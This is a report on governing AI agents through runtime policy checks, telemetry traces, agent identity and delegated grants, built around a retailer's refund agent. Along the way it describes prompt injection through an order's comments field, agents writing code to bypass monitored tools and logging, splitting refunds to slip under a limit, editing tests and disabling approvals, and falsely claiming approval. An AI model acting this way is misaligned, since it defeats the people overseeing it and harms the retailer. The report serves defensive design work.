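# Governing AI Agents with Telemetry and Control Planes

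## Governing AI agents by checking what they do

An AI agent is a language model that completes a task by choosing a series of actions and carrying them out with software tools. Besides answering a customer's question about a late parcel, as a chatbot can, an agent can look up the order, refund the customer and send a confirmation email. Organisations that deploy agents need a way to make them follow rules. In one family of methods, software checks each step an agent proposes against a stated rule, allows or blocks it, and keeps a record for people to inspect later. Telemetry is the data a running system emits about what it is doing, and the control plane is the part of the system that sets and distributes the rules.

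The rest of this report uses the example of a retailer's customer-service agent, which has tools to read orders, issue refunds and send email. The retailer's policy requires a person to approve any refund above $100. Enforcing this rule on every run, and being able to show that it was followed, takes much more work than writing it down.

### How a model comes to act

A language model by itself only produces output, mostly text. The program that runs the agent is called the harness. It passes messages to the model, carries out the actions the model requests and usually writes the log. The documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) repeats this description.

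An AI agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a particular function with particular arguments. According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the model only emits a structured request, and other software performs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle for its own models and includes refunds for lost orders among its examples of what a tool might do.

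For the retailer, the cycle starts when the harness sends the model the customer's message, with a description of each tool and the arguments it takes. The model responds with a request to read the order. The harness queries the order database, then sends the model the whole conversation again with the result added. The model may then request a $250 refund. This request is only a function name and a number in a message, so no money has moved yet. The harness, or a service behind it, still has to issue the refund, and a check can run before it does. The cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

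The company that deploys an agent cannot always check a tool call before it runs. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and a customer's application normally sees those calls only after they have finished. The retailer can decide whether to switch such tools on, but its own harness usually cannot refuse a particular call.

A harness also contains its own controls. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides a harness into eight components, two of which restrict what the agent may do. Sandboxing sets technical boundaries, such as which files and networks the agent's code can reach. The permission model sorts the actions inside those boundaries into automatic, needing approval and prohibited. The paper separates the two because either can fail while the other works. A perfect sandbox could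 keep the retailer's agent out of the payroll system and still let it issue a $5,000 refund, since issuing refunds is part of its job.

### Why a written policy or a launch review is not enough

If the retailer puts the $100 rule in a handbook and tries the agent on a few hundred sample complaints before launch, it will have checked only a sample of what the agent might do. These precautions would be more effective for conventional software, because programmers fix the sequence of operations in advance. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue that agents are different because the model picks each step at run time. They describe an agent's behaviour on a task as an execution path, a sequence of steps that each have a type, an input and an output. They have seen paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. The same agent may use different tools,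 in a different order, each time it does the same task, so a reviewer has no single path to approve before launch.

The steps also affect one another, since the output of one becomes part of the input to the next. Reading a customer's order is harmless, and so is sending an email. Reading one customer's order and then emailing the details to another customer is a data breach, and inspecting either step alone would not reveal it. (Rules that depend on earlier steps need more machinery than a limit on an amount.)

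An agent may also change after the review. If it can write and run code, it could write its own function for sending email and so avoid the tool that the company monitors. In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues called this an emerging concern because most agents in companies could not run code without constraints. By October, Gertler and colleagues described leading coding agents that already generate parts of their own harness. A customer-service agent has less need to write and run code, and a retailer can avoid this problem by withholding that ability.

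Outsiders can also steer an agent through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the agent reads so that it acts against its user's wishes. For example, a customer might write in the comments field of an order that the agent should ignore its limits and refund the full price. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a database can keep commands and data strictly apart, but a language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. It has no built-in boundary between the developer's instructions and a stranger's text. Training and careful formatting make a successful attack less likely, but he thinks they may never eliminate the risk. He therefore advises designers to ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools,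 and to limit those actions with conventional software that contains no language model. This advice is especially relevant to the retailer's agent, which reads messages from strangers all day and has a refund tool.

Launch review is still useful because some conditions depend only on facts about the agent that hold before any task begins, such as whether it has a named owner and a stated purpose, or whether its prompts and tools still match the version that reviewers saw. Kaptein and colleagues propose that software check these conditions when an agent is registered or starts a task, and reject any agent that fails. These checks cannot establish whether a later refund will stay within the limit.

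### Instructing, observing and preventing

People who say that an agent "has a rule" may mean any of three things, and the $100 limit looks different under each.

The retailer might add a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with each request, telling the agent never to refund more than $100 without approval. This probably works most of the time, but if the model misreads the sentence or a prompt injection overrides it, nothing else stops the payment. Gertler and colleagues call persistent instructions of this kind "model-visible context, not an enforced permission rule". Asking the agent to review its own work has a similar weakness, because the review runs under the agent's own authority.

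The retailer might instead observe the agent by logging every refund and comparing the log with the policy each night. This would catch an unapproved $250 refund, but only after the customer had the money. Kaptein and colleagues point out that checking afterwards is sometimes the only option, because a company that uses another firm's agent may receive logs but have no way to interrupt it. Observation may also expose attackers before they succeed. David C expects them to need several attempts to refine an injection, which could appear in the logs as a run of failed tool calls.

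To prevent the payment, something outside the model has to examine the request before the payment system acts on it. The bluntest option is ordinary access control, where an agent with no refund tool can't issue refunds. The retailer wants small refunds to go through, so its check has to look at the amount. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, a tutorial from Amazon's cloud business, shows how to build almost exactly this. The developer defines a refund tool and writes a rule that permits refunds below $1,000; a test request for $500 passes and one for $2,000 fails. The service refuses anything that no rule permits, and it decides outside the agent's code, so the agent's instructions don't affect the result. A real deployment would need to check both the amount and who is asking, but the tutorial turns off caller authentication for simplicity.

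Human approval can fall under any of these headings, which is one reason for the confusion. If the system prompt tells the model to ask a supervisor first, approval is an instruction. If the payment service rejects every refund above $100 that lacks a recorded approval, approval is part of prevention. Even then, the supervisor may not review requests properly. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a large group of agents can generate more requests than people can meaningfully review, and that a reviewer who is short of time and given too much context may approve a request without checking it. They see approval as something a governing system calls on, and think the hard part is deciding when to ask for it and what to show the reviewer.

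Prevention also assumes that the agent can reach the payment provider only through the check. If the agent has another way in, such as a password left in a file it can read, it can bypass the check.

### Control planes, decision points and enforcement points

The terms used to describe such checks come from computer networking. A router works out where traffic should go and moves each packet of data along. *Forwarding and Control Element Separation (ForCES) Framework* (Yang, Dantu and colleagues, 2004) assigns the first job to the control plane and the second to the forwarding plane, or data plane, an idea already familiar from telephone signalling networks in the 1990s. In the usual description, given in *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015), the control plane decides how devices should handle packets and sends them those decisions, and the data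 plane forwards, drops or changes packets accordingly. For AI agents, the data plane is where agents do their work and call their tools, and the control plane is where an organisation sets the rules for that work.

Companies now use the term much more loosely. IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* defines it as the system that "deploys, operates, monitors and governs" agents, and includes request routing, telemetry and memory. AWS's *AgentRegistry Control Plane API Reference* (2026) uses it for managing a catalogue of agents and tools, while a separate data plane handles searches of the catalogue. The research firm Forrester made it a market category in December 2025, and its *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market* covers inventory, policy, monitoring, coordination and audit. *The Control Plane for AI Agents*, by Fiddler AI, itself a vendor, says that sellers attach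 the phrase to whatever they already had, from identity brokers to dashboards. The complaint is fair, since network engineers put the monitoring and configuration of devices in a third plane, the management plane, which the agent market has largely merged with the control plane.

From here on, this report uses "control plane" in the narrower sense of the part of a system that sets and distributes the rules for agents. This excludes dashboards that only display activity. It also excludes gateways, the services that an agent's tool calls must pass through, because they are in the data plane and apply rules that the control plane supplies.

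For each request, a decision point works out whether the action is allowed, and an enforcement point lets it through or stops it. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) defined both terms for networks in which applications could reserve bandwidth. Routers at the time granted a reservation if they had the capacity, but network managers also wanted the decision to depend on who was asking and the time of day. Working all of that out inside every router made little sense. In the framework, the enforcement point in the router describes each request to the decision point, waits for the answer, and then accepts or refuses the request.

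Much of the design works for agents unchanged. The enforcement point must consult the decision point even when a request arrives with no policy information, so that nobody can escape the rules by omitting it. The decision point may reverse an earlier decision at any time. The two points can run on the same machine or far apart, and a local decision point can refuse a request quickly while a central one makes the final decision. Because the enforcement and decision points are separate, staff at a retailer with twenty agents can lower the refund limit from $100 to $50 in one place without changing the agents.

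### One refund from request to audit

Suppose a customer writes that a $250 coat arrived torn.

1. The harness opens a task under the agent's own registered identity and notes which customer's complaint the agent is handling.
2. The control plane has already sent the decision point the current refund rule: amounts up to $100 may proceed, and anything higher needs a supervisor's approval.
3. The model reads the order and emits a tool call for a $250 refund. The enforcement point holds the call and consults the decision point, which finds no approval. A supervisor looks at the order and approves that amount for that order. On a second check the decision point allows the call, and the enforcement point passes it to the payment service.
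4. The system records the agent's identity, the request, the version of the rule, both decisions, the supervisor's name and the payment service's confirmation.
5. Months later an auditor picks the payment from a bank statement, finds the matching record and works out whether the rule in force that day allowed it.

If the supervisor had refused, the harness would have returned the refusal to the model as the result of its tool call. The model could then have tried something else, such as offering the customer $100 or issuing three refunds of about $83 each. A rule that checks each refund separately would have allowed all three, because each was below the limit.

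### Enforcement and proof

The retailer built the check and can watch it work, but the auditor in the last step sees only a log that the retailer supplied. A rule is enforced when actions that break it cannot take effect. Its enforcement is verifiable when somebody with no reason to trust the operator can establish it from evidence. A company may enforce a rule without its enforcement being verifiable.

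Kaptein and colleagues insist that a rule at the decision point should always give the same result for the same inputs, so that an auditor with those inputs can rerun the rule and compare results. If a second language model were used as the judge, it might give a different answer when rerun, and the auditor could not tell whether the log was wrong or the model's output had changed.

Repeating the decisions in a log tests only the decisions that were recorded. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a division of labour in which the harness logs every step, so the main evidence about an agent comes from software that its operator controls and could alter. The auditor began with the bank statement because a payment with no matching record would reveal a gap that can't be found by reading the log alone.

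The auditor also needs to know which controls were switched on at the time. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete work, then gives a new tool permission to write data, then disables the approval requirement for that tool. Each change might not look alarming on its own, and a log of only refunds would contain none of them.

Conversely, a retailer with no check at all might keep records that nobody could alter. Those records would prove that its agent had paid out $250 without asking anyone.

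## Recording what an agent does

Auditing the refund for the torn coat requires a record of the order lookup, the refund request, the supervisor's approval and the payment. Most companies already have tools for recording steps like these, which they use to find faults in ordinary software. The tools store the record of each whole task as a trace, which consists of spans, the timed records of single steps.

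### How software produces a trace

Spans come from instrumentation, which is code that records when a step starts and ends and what it involved. Developers can put this code in the harness by writing it themselves or installing a library that wraps the functions the agent already uses. They can also put it in a gateway, where it covers every agent whose calls pass through. A third option is the operating system. On Linux, eBPF runs small monitoring programs inside the system's core that can report network connections without any change to the agent's code.

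Identifiers link the spans. When the retailer's harness opens a task, it generates a random trace ID. Every span carries that ID, its own ID and the ID of the span that contains it, so software can rebuild the order and nesting of the steps. If the harness calls a separate payment service, it sends the trace ID and the current span's ID in the request header, and the payment service copies them onto its own spans. If the payment service ignores the header, somebody has to match the two records later by time or order number.

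The harness sends its spans to a collector, a program that receives spans from many sources, can filter or redact them, and forwards them to a database. Libraries normally export a span when the step it records ends, so the record of a refund usually arrives after the money has moved.

The usual standard for this is OpenTelemetry, an open-source project formed in 2019 by merging two competing projects. *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026), from the foundation that hosts the project, reports over 12,000 contributors and describes it as ready for widespread production use. OpenTelemetry also publishes semantic conventions, agreed names and meanings for the fields on a span. With them, one query can find every tool call, whichever framework made it.

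Someone still has to write the instrumentation for each framework and update it when the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (November 2026) says this takes substantial engineering time. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of the work, with engineers reviewing the result. Instrumentation in the operating system avoids some of this effort, and OpenTelemetry released version 1.0.0 of its own eBPF tool for this purpose in 2026.

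### The refund as a span

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span for running a tool. For the $250 refund, it might look like this:

| Field | Example value | What it records | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace ID | `7c1e…09ab` | The task this step belongs to | On every span |
| Span ID | `51d0…c3` | This step | On every span |
| Parent span ID | `a92f…17` | The agent run that contains this step | On every span inside another |
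| Start and end | 14:03:07.12 to 14:03:07.48 | When the tool ran | On every span |
| Span name | `execute_tool issue_refund` | A readable label | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` | The kind of step | Required |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `issue_refund` | Which tool ran | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.type` | `function` | The agent supplied the arguments and the application ran the code | Recommended if available |
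| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `call_8842` | The model's request that led to this step | Recommended if available |
| `error.type` | (absent) | The kind of failure | Required after an error |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | order 51907, amount 250 | What the agent asked for | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | refunded, payment 30518 | What the tool returned | Opt-in |

The refund amount appears only in the tool call's arguments, which a library following the conventions does not record unless the retailer turns that on. With the default settings, the record would show that the agent called the refund tool at 14:03 without an error, but not whether it asked for $25 or $250, so nobody could use the record to check the $100 rule.

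The refund's span sits inside a larger one that covers the agent's whole run. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields on the larger span for the agent's ID and version, the conversation, the model that the harness requested and the model that responded. An auditor who finds that the agent began refunding more in March can check whether the model changed that month. The list of tools available to the agent is another opt-in field, so a default trace would not show that the agent had a new tool until the agent used it.

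### Changing names and missing fields

The conventions for generative AI are much less settled than the rest of OpenTelemetry. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, noted in May that they still had "Development" status, meaning they may change. In June the project moved them into their own repository and left a notice at the old address (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). Wang (2026) reported in October, in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, that the new repository had made no official release by 21 August.

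These changes can break a compliance query without anybody noticing. According to Greptime's list of versions, version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry asked existing libraries to keep emitting the older version by default so that upgrades would not disrupt users. A retailer with two agents built on different libraries may therefore store the same fact under two names, and a search for one name will miss the records stored under the other. The collector can translate the old names if somebody keeps the translation up to date.

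A larger difficulty is that the conventions describe operations, and many policies depend on facts about the data and the people involved. As of April 2026, the agent and tool spans had no standard field for any of these:

- **Data sensitivity.** To stop the agent from emailing one customer's order to another, a check must know that the order contains personal data, and whose it is.
- **Jurisdiction.** A span may contain a server's address, but a rule about keeping European data in Europe needs the server's country and the origin of the data.
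- **Approval.** The auditor needs the supervisor's name, the decision, and the order and amount that it covered.
- **Purpose.** A conversation ID links the opening of a customer's record to a chat, but does not state which complaint justified opening it.

Companies can add their own fields. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) extends OpenTelemetry with fields for data classification, sensitivity, jurisdiction and lineage, but defines no separate field for approval or purpose. But a rule written for one company's custom fields won't work on another's, and someone has to fill the fields in correctly. Pathak and Jain attribute about 35% of the violations their system missed in one test to ambiguous classification of personal data.

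### Turning traces into compliance evidence

A compliance officer who receives thousands of raw spans will struggle to find the few that matter, and the company may delete the spans after a few weeks to save money. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a product that selects and packages the relevant spans, and demonstrates it on an assistant that recommends whether to approve loans.

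The developer first registers the assistant as high-risk. Before a request reaches the model, one check looks for prompt injection and can block the request, and another replaces personal details such as email addresses with placeholders. Traccia then records the model call and attaches hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data that changes if anybody alters the data. A person reviews the trace, and Traccia stores the reviewer's identity, decision and comments. Finally, Traccia exports the run history, policy settings, incidents and reviews as one file with its own hash. Labels link each record to an article of the EU AI Act, such as Article 12 on record-keeping or Article 14 on human oversight.

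Traccia also looks for safeguards that should have run and didn't. It uses the trace to determine whether an agent calls a model or uses tools, and reports any part that no safety check covered. It can recognise a check when the developer has labelled it, when the model provider reports stopping an answer, or when a tool's error message contains certain keywords. The keyword method seems likely to make mistakes, since a tool may report that something was "blocked" for reasons unrelated to safety.

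The loan assistant is an illustration, and the paper contains no measured results. It gives no error rates for detecting injections or missing safeguards, and describes no trial with an auditor. Its authors, who work at Algen.AI and also set out Traccia's development plans, compare Traccia with eight other products by listing features. They say the system mostly observes and raises alerts, and they leave active blocking of agents to future work.

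It is also easy to read too much into the labels. A record marked "Article 14" may prove that a reviewer pressed a button, but the reviewer may have spent only two seconds on the case. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that Traccia supports a company's compliance work but does not replace it.

### Where to observe an agent

The same refund can leave evidence in several places:

| Observation point | What it captures | What it misses | Who controls it |
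|---|---|---|---|
| Model's stated reasoning | The model's account of its plan and grounds | Whether the account is true, and anything the model omits | The model writes it; the provider decides how much to release |
| Harness | Messages, tool calls, arguments, results and their order | Actions by code that runs outside the instrumented functions | The agent's developer or operator |
| Gateway | Calls that pass through it, and whether it allowed them | Direct connections, and earlier steps that the harness doesn't report to it | The operator's security team or a vendor |
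| Operating system | Programs, files and network connections, including those of code the agent wrote | The business meaning of an action, and work on other machines | Whoever administers the machine |
| Receiving service | The effect, such as a payment or a sent email | The agent's reasons, and attempts that never arrived | The payment or email provider, or another department |

The harness usually provides the fullest record, though the level of detail depends on the framework. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) points out that some frameworks let outside code run at every step, while simple wrappers around a model provider's service mainly expose actions. The harness is also close to the agent, and an agent that writes code could bypass logging code that runs inside its own process. Kaptein and colleagues describe safety checks placed there as self-regulation.

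Suppose the agent writes a script that contacts the payment provider directly and refunds $250. The harness records that the agent ran a script. The gateway records nothing, since the call never passed through it. The operating system records a connection to the provider's address, and the provider records the refund. Someone who compares the provider's records with the gateway's will find a refund that passed no check, and the other records can help explain it.

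Stated reasoning is the weakest of these sources as evidence of what an agent did. A model writes its reasoning like any other text, and its next tool call may not match it. The model can write "the supervisor has approved this" when no supervisor exists, whereas a payment appears in the provider's records only if the provider processed it. Reasoning may also be missing from the trace because the standard agent spans do not expose a model's private reasoning, as Wang notes.

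To audit the $100 rule, the retailer needs the amount, the approval and the version of the rule in force, none of which depends on the model's chain of thought. Naik and colleagues argue that an agent's compliance can't be audited from a trace without the chain of thought, because nobody can recover the reason for an action. This goes too far, since auditing the $100 rule doesn't require that reason.

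An agent's recorded reasoning is more useful for finding out why something went wrong. If the reasoning repeats an instruction from the comments field of an order, the investigator has good reason to suspect prompt injection. Wang and colleagues want systems to log changes of goal and retrievals from memory because they believe most violations by agents begin with these events. Logging them might give early warning, but a logged change of goal is still only the software's description of what the agent is trying to do.

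### Measuring behaviour from traces

With enough traces, a company can measure how often its agent breaks a rule. The violation rate is the number of actions that broke the rule divided by the number of actions to which the rule applied. Suppose the retailer's agent handles 100,000 tasks in a month and issues 2,000 refunds above $100, 20 of them without the required approval. The violation rate is 1%. If the retailer divides by all tasks instead, it can report 0.02%, but that figure is lower only because it includes tasks to which the rule didn't apply.

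The numerator of the violation rate is uncertain too. Researchers testing a system can plant a known number of violations and count how many it stops, as Pathak and Jain do. In normal operation nobody knows the true total, so the rate includes only the violations found in the records. If a retailer improves its logging, its violation rate may rise even though its agent's behavior hasn't changed.

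Approval rates are harder to interpret. If supervisors approve 99% of requests, the agent may be asking for sensible refunds, or the supervisors may be approving without reading. Recording how long each decision took would help distinguish the two, because a supervisor who approves a request in two seconds can't have examined the order and a photograph of the coat.

Drift is a change in behaviour compared with an earlier baseline. Suppose 12% of tasks ended in a refund during the agent's first months, and this week 150 of 1,000 did, or 15%. If nothing had changed, and tasks were independent of one another, the weekly figure would have a standard error of

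√(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0103,

or about one percentage point. A rise of three points is 2.9 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The cause could be a new model, a wave of prompt injections or a faulty batch of coats. The model and agent version on each span can help to test the first of these, and sales records the last. The choice of baseline matters as well. If the retailer compares each week only with the week before, its refund rate could double over a year without any single week looking unusual.

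### How sampling hides rare violations

Companies often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. This works well for finding slow services, because a fault that affects a tenth of all requests will show up in almost any sample. Rare violations are different. If a system keeps each trace with probability *s*, independently of the others, and *k* traces contain a violation, the chance that it keeps none of those is

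P(miss all) = (1 − *s*)^*k*.

Suppose the retailer improves its checks until only 5 of its 100,000 monthly tasks contain an unapproved refund. If it keeps 1% of traces, the chance of missing all five is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. If it keeps 10%, the chance is still about 59%. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the retailer would have to keep about 45% of its traces.

A sample with no violations is therefore weak evidence that the full record has none. If the retailer examines 1,000 random traces and finds no violations, the true rate could be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. Across 100,000 tasks, that would be about 300 unapproved refunds.

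Many systems decide whether to keep a trace when it begins, before the agent has done anything. Even a system that decides when the refund's own span opens has little information. The only field that libraries should supply for sampling at that point under OpenTelemetry's conventions is the kind of operation, so the data may show that a tool is about to run but not the refund amount. If the retailer waits until the task ends, it can keep every trace with a refund above $100 or a refused call and sample the rest, but it has to hold every span until then.

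A simpler option still is to make sure the rule doesn't depend on sampled data. The retailer can write a short record of every refund and every refund decision, and sample only the bulky data about how the agent reached each decision.

### Volume, privacy and surveillance

Agent traces are large partly because each model call includes the whole conversation so far, so recording every input in full stores the early messages many times. If a task takes 20 model calls and each adds 2 kilobytes to the conversation, the recorded inputs total 420 kilobytes, although the conversation itself is only 40 kilobytes. Splitting a conversation into smaller records can also cause problems. Greptime says that an earlier design, which logged each message as a separate event, filled long conversations with events that were hard to query. Pathak and Jain write that fifty agents can produce over 10,000 interactions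 an hour, though they give no source for the figure.

Customers often type sensitive information into chat windows, such as addresses, card numbers and accounts of their illnesses, and a full trace copies all of it into a system that many engineers can search. OpenTelemetry therefore advises libraries to leave out instructions, inputs and outputs by default. Traccia can redact text that matches set patterns before a trace leaves the company's application. This should work well for email addresses, which have a regular form, but it will probably miss sensitive details in ordinary prose, such as a customer's explanation that she is returning a coat because her husband has died.

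Traces also record what employees do. The refund record must include the supervisor's name, and the times of a few hundred decisions show how fast that supervisor works. Traces from an internal agent that answers staff questions could reveal who has been asking about sick leave or how to file a complaint. Misusing this data could also weaken refund reviews. If managers rank supervisors by speed, supervisors have a reason to approve refunds without looking at them.

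One way to address these problems is to keep two kinds of record under different rules. The first describes the decision and includes the agent, the tool, the amount, the version of the rule, the outcome and the approver. It is small, so the retailer can keep one for every refund for years. Auditors and engineers can have ready access to it, perhaps with a code in place of the supervisor's name. The second holds the messages and documents, which the retailer stores elsewhere, deletes sooner and opens only to a few people with a stated reason. For production systems that handle sensitive or bulky content, OpenTelemetry similarly recommends storing the content externally and putting a reference to it on the span. Traccia also keeps its reviews and incident records in a separate database, so they remain when the company deletes old traces.

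Separating decision records from message content takes some design work. OpenTelemetry puts the refund amount in the same opt-in field as every other argument, so the retailer has to copy the amount into a separate field if it wants to check the refund rule without opening the content. Decision records can also disclose something about the customer, for example through a tool name such as `bereavement_refund`. Deleting the messages also limits later investigations. An auditor can still establish that a supervisor approved $250 for order 51907, but not whether the customer said that the coat was torn.

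## Agent identity and delegated authority

A decision record can name an agent and an approver, but those names are only as reliable as the logins used to verify them. Suppose the retailer lets its customer-service agent refund up to $100 but doesn't let its marketing agent issue refunds. To apply those rules, a decision point must identify which agent is making the request. It must also check what permission the agent has and whom it is acting for, since an agent may show a customer her own order but not her neighbour's. An auditor needs the same three facts months later to trace a payment to anyone.

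### Shared accounts and borrowed rights

The quickest way to connect an agent to a company's systems is to give it an existing password or key, and many companies seem to do this. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and products, cites figures that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, which are long passwords that software uses to call a service. Only 21.9% give agents their own identities.

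Suppose the retailer's customer-service, marketing and warehouse agents all use one service account. The account needs every permission that any of the three needs, so the marketing agent can issue refunds. The payment provider's records show the same account name for every refund, whichever agent issued it. If somebody steals the account's key, the retailer can't cut off the thief without stopping all three agents.

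When an agent runs under an employee's login, the log can attribute the agent's actions to the employee. Suppose a supervisor asks an agent on her laptop to summarise the day's complaints, using her account, which can also approve large refunds. If one complaint contains a prompt injection, the agent could approve a refund, and the log would name her as the approver. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that agents with local user accounts can impersonate their users. This undermines non-repudiation, the ability to show who took an action so that they can't credibly deny it.

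Even an agent with its own account can become a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The retailer's agent is allowed to read every order because any customer might complain. If a customer asks for her neighbour's order and the database checks only the agent's rights, it will return the order. The database should check both the agent's and the customer's rights, and return the order only if it belongs to that customer. This check doesn't help when an attacker's instructions stay within the rights of the person the agent is serving. For example, an attacker could use an email to instruct the supervisor's agent to approve a refund, which the supervisor has the right to do.

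### Registering an agent

A registry lists the agents that a company has approved. The entry for the retailer's agent would list its approved tools and name an owner, who can answer questions about the agent and switch it off. It would state a purpose, such as resolving complaints about orders, so that a reviewer can object if somebody later adds a tool for changing staff salaries. It would also give a risk class, which determines how much review the agent needs. An agent that moves money needs more review than one that only reads the product catalogue.

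Each entry needs an identifier. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) would require exactly one for each agent. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards. Any program could present the customer-service agent's identifier, so the agent also needs a credential, such as a certificate that works only with a matching secret key. The draft recommends short-lived credentials and forbids giving the language model access to them. The harness can add the credential after the model requests a tool, so a prompt injection can't make the model reveal it.

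During a sale, the retailer might run 200 copies of the same agent. Otsuka and colleagues therefore distinguish an agent's identity (its configuration) from a workload's identity (one running process). An investigator needs both to find out which copy issued a refund.

### What a definition hash can detect

The registry can also hold a hash of the agent's definition. The retailer puts the system prompt, tool descriptions, model version, settings and harness version into one file and computes the hash when reviewers approve the file. The file's contents need a fixed order, because listing the same tools in a different order would change the hash.

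When the agent starts, software outside it rebuilds the file from what is about to run and compares the hashes. If they differ, the software withholds the agent's credential, so the agent can't reach the order database or the payment service. Under the IETF draft, configuration and software integrity may influence whether an agent gets a credential, but the draft doesn't require this check. Because short-lived credentials need renewing, the company can repeat the comparison every few minutes.

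The comparison would catch an extra email tool or a system prompt change that raised the limit from $100 to $1,000, but it can't establish that the approved definition was sound.

It also can't detect a change in behaviour when the definition stays the same. A model provider may update a model without changing its name, and the payments team may change what the refund tool does without changing its description. Notes the agent saved from earlier conversations can affect its decisions, as can a prompt injection in today's message, but neither is part of the definition. Even if nothing changes, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, a model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do, and the retailer still has to check its traces for drift.

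Hashes work best for agents that rarely change. A coding agent that writes parts of its own harness would keep failing the comparison, and its owner would have to decide which parts to freeze.

### Agent 365 as an inventory

Microsoft put Agent 365, a commercial registry and management service for agents, on general sale on 1 May 2026 for $15 per user per month. The announcement promises a single control plane for agents "regardless of how or where they work". The list of functions at launch was more modest:

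| Function | Status on 1 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Managing agents that act for a user | Generally available |
| Managing agents that work in the background with their own access | Generally available |
| Managing agents that join team workflows with their own access | Public preview |
| Network controls for Copilot Studio agents and agents on users' devices | Generally available |
| Importing lists of agents from Amazon's and Google's clouds | Public preview |
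| Starting, stopping and deleting agents on those clouds | Promised "soon" |
| Finding OpenClaw, a personal agent, on Windows devices and blocking common ways of running it | Early-access customers |
| Mapping the identities and cloud resources that a local agent can reach | Preview due in June 2026 |
| Blocking malicious behaviour by managed coding agents as they run | Preview due in June 2026 |

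The retailer's agent would fall under background agents with their own access. Microsoft's table marks these as generally available, but the introduction to the same announcement lists agents with their own credentials among the new previews. A buyer would have to ask which is right.

An inventory contains only the agents that somebody registers or that software discovers. Discovery on Windows devices began with OpenClaw, with GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code to follow, so it could easily miss an agent that an employee built. Microsoft's Agent 365 announcement doesn't mention comparing an agent's definition with an approved version, so the product may not detect an altered prompt. Microsoft offers praise from a partner and a customer as evidence that the product works, but no measurements.

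### Passing authority to a second agent

Registration establishes which agent is acting. The agent also needs a grant, which specifies whose authority the agent has, what it may do and for how long. Most grants use OAuth 2.0, the standard used when people allow one application to access their account in another.

Suppose the retailer divides the work between a service agent, which talks to customers, and a payments agent, which issues refunds. For the torn coat, authority could pass between them as follows:

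1. The service agent's harness asks the retailer's authorisation server for permission to refund $250. The supervisor signs in to the server directly, so the agent never sees her password, and approves the request.
2. The server issues a case grant, valid for ten minutes. It names the supervisor and the service agent, and lets the agent read order 51907 and arrange a refund of up to $250.
3. The service agent's harness returns the case grant to the server and asks for a narrower one for the payments agent. The server checks that the request fits within the case grant. It then issues a payment grant, which allows one refund of exactly $250 on order 51907 within two minutes.
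4. The payments agent's harness presents the payment grant and the agent's own credential to the payment service, which checks both and pays the customer.

The payments agent can't read the order or refund a different one, even if an attacker takes it over. Otsuka and colleagues call this scope attenuation, which means each handover must narrow the permitted actions. If P₀ is the set of actions the supervisor can take, P₁ the set in the case grant and P₂ the set in the payment grant, then P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀.

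This condition doesn't limit the total. The service agent could obtain payment grants of $250 for three different payments agents. Each would fit within the case grant, but together they would allow $750. To prevent this, the server must keep a running total for each case grant, and the payment service must reject any payment grant it has already used.

To recover the chain later, an auditor needs matching entries in several records:

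| Record | What it must hold | What the auditor can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Each agent's identifier, owner and approved hash on that date | Who was responsible for each agent, and which definition the reviewers had approved |
| Authorisation server: case grant | Grant ID, supervisor, service agent, order, limit, start and expiry | That the supervisor authorised this refund |
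| Authorisation server: payment grant | Grant ID, case grant's ID, both agents, the narrower permission | How the payments agent got its authority |
| Both harnesses | Shared trace ID, the request between the agents, the tool call | What the service agent asked for |
| Payment service | Payment 30518, payment grant's ID, payments agent, order, amount, time | Which authority this payment used |

The auditor starts with payment 30518, finds the payment grant, follows its reference to the case grant and reaches the supervisor. The records should hold the grants' IDs or hashes rather than the grants themselves, because someone who copied a live grant from a log might be able to use it.

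The IETF draft's minimum audit record includes the agent, the person or system it acts for, the action, the decision and an identifier linking related events, but not the ID of the parent grant. A company could meet the minimum and still struggle to show which of several grants the payments agent's authority came from, although the draft separately recommends that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain.

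### Confirmation and authorisation

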